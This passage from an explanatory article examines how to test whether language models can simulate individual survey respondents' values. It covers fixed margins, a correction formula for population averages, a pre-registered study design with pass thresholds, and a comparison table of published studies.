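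The 16 counted as evidence only because the margin was fixed. If researchers could choose a margin for each comparison after seeing the predictions, the unresponsive model would produce about 49 such successes on average. A margin must also be narrow enough for a trivial prediction to fail. In tests of individuals, that prediction is the item mean.

### Matching the test to the claim

Many uses of simulated respondents don't require them to match specific individuals, and insisting that they do would rule out useful work. The Dutch study recommends the most caution when predicting individuals' answers and the least when estimating distributions of answers, particularly for questions that have few answer options and on which most people agree.

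Hullman and colleagues draw the line between exploratory and confirmatory research. A simulation can suggest which hypotheses to test even if nobody can guarantee its accuracy. To confirm a hypothesis without that guarantee, researchers need to combine the simulation with human data. One way to estimate an average is:

corrected average = human average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for a larger sample)

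Suppose 200 people give an average answer of 5.0. The model predicts an average of 5.6 for them and 5.8 for 5,000 others from the same population. With λ set to 1, the corrected average is 5.0 − (5.6 − 5.8), or 5.2. The model overestimates the 200 people's average by 0.6, but this error cancels out because it affects both of the model's averages.

The method therefore gives a valid average even if the model predicts individuals poorly, but it then adds little precision. In one study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions improved precision no more than 1,275 extra human decisions would have.

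Without such a correction, high accuracy is not enough. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which predictions were right 90% of the time, but the 95% confidence intervals from a regression that used them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The errors did not average out because they were related to the characteristics under study.

A simulated group can also behave realistically when its members don't. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), a version of Llama 4 came fairly close to people's collective behaviour in games played on a network, although its individual decisions differed from theirs. The paper concludes that such a model may be useful for studying collective outcomes but not for understanding how individuals respond to incentives.

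Some claims about populations depend on who gives which answer, so the argument against strict tests does not apply to them. *What People Almost Did* (2026) gives the example of teenagers who hold back from posting online. A simulation could reproduce the share who stay silent but attribute the silence to the wrong teenagers, which would mislead anyone trying to help the silent ones. If a company claims that its model represents a particular customer's values, no population result can support that claim.

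An assistant that knows a user's two most important values in a given situation could be useful for some purposes even if it is wrong about the other 17. Any claim about how accurately it represents the user should be limited to those two values.

### A design with results fixed in advance

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can infer people's values from a short survey. They recruit 1,000 adults, 500 in each of two languages. Everyone answers 60 items, 12 on each of five values, and answers them again four weeks later. Each person also decides how much of a €20 bonus to give to charity.

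The model receives each person's demographics and first answers to 20 items, then predicts their answers to the other 40. Of those 40 items, 20 come from published surveys and 20 are new. After the model's training ends, the researchers write the new items and collect all the answers. If they train the model further, they don't use data from these people or the 40 hidden items.

For the main score, they use other people's answers in the same language to estimate how demographics relate to each item. They subtract the demographic prediction from each person's answer and remove the part related to demographics from the model's predictions in the same way. For each of the 20 new items, they correlate what remains of the answers with what remains of the predictions, then average these correlations. They square the average and divide the result by the correlation between what remains of people's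 answers on the two occasions.

If the model's correlation and the human retest correlation are both 0.60, the score is 0.60²/0.60, or 60%. This means the model accounts for 60% of the stable differences that demographics don't explain. If the model's correlation were 0.25 instead, the score would be about 10%. A negative correlation counts as zero.

| Check | Result needed to pass | What failure would suggest |
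|---|---|---|
| Individual differences | Main score of at least 50% | The model misses most of what distinguishes people with the same demographics |
| Right person | Correct pairing beats 99% of 10,000 reassignments within demographic groups | The predictions fit the group, not the person |
| Wording | Score of at least 40% with reworded items and reversed options | The result depends on one version of the questionnaire |
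| Training data | Score on published items at most 10 points above the score on new ones | The model may rely on published results |
| Separate values | People's scores on each value correlate most with the model's prediction of that value | The model ranks people on something more general, such as religiosity |
| Languages | Scores in the two languages within 10 points of each other | The conclusion may hold in only one language |
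| Unusual people | Score of at least 40% for the quarter with the least typical known answers | The model works mainly for typical people |
| Behaviour | The model predicts donations better than demographics do | The result covers what people say, not what they do |

The thresholds are judgements, and other researchers could defend different ones. A model that reaches 50% captures at least as much of the stable difference between people as it misses. The low figures Ahn and colleagues found would fall far short. Park and colleagues' best result might come close, but they used a different measure that did not remove the effect of demographics.

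The reassignment check is still necessary after subtracting the demographic prediction, because a simple regression can miss the effects of combinations of demographic traits. For example, education might be related to how much people value tradition only among young people. The language check also requires that people's own answers pass a test of measurement invariance. The researchers should run this test first and drop any item that fails.

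The sample must be large enough to keep the confidence interval narrow, because Shao and colleagues count a result as a match only if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. Suppose the margin is 10 points and a sample of 1,000 people gives a standard error of 4 points for the difference between languages. The interval then extends 6.6 points either way, so the observed difference must be below 3.4 points to pass. With 200 people, the interval would extend about 15 points either way, and even a model with identical scores in both languages would fail.

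The researchers should also decide in advance how to interpret mixed results. A model that failed only the behaviour check might represent the values people report but not how they act on them. A model that scored 10% and passed the reassignment check would contain some information about individuals, but far too little to represent their values.

### What published studies have tested

The table compares some of the main studies that gave models more than demographic labels. A dash means the study's main results don't include that check.

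| Study | Better than the item mean or most common answer | Better than demographics | Reassignment check | Compared with human retest | New items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, trained model | Yes | Yes | – | – | No, only new people |
| Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Toubia and colleagues, as reanalysed by Ahn and colleagues | No | – | – | Yes | Yes |
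| Peng and colleagues, as reanalysed by Ahn and colleagues | No | Slightly | Passed, but not within demographic groups | Estimated from other items | Yes |
| *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* | – | Slightly | – | – | Yes |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Yes, compared with unpersonalised replies | Yes | – | – | Yes, new dilemmas |

Park and colleagues' study meets the most requirements. Because participants' answers were private, the model is unlikely to have seen them in training, although many of the questions are public. Park and colleagues also tested predictions of behaviour, for which the detailed records worked no better than demographics. Kumagae and Kaneko note that the study does not establish whether the simulated respondents reproduce the relations between attitudes.

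Researchers could run part of the stricter design on existing data. Park's participants and those in Twin-2K-500 answered many items twice, so researchers could reassign predictions within demographic groups without new interviews. Testing new items and a second language would require a new survey.
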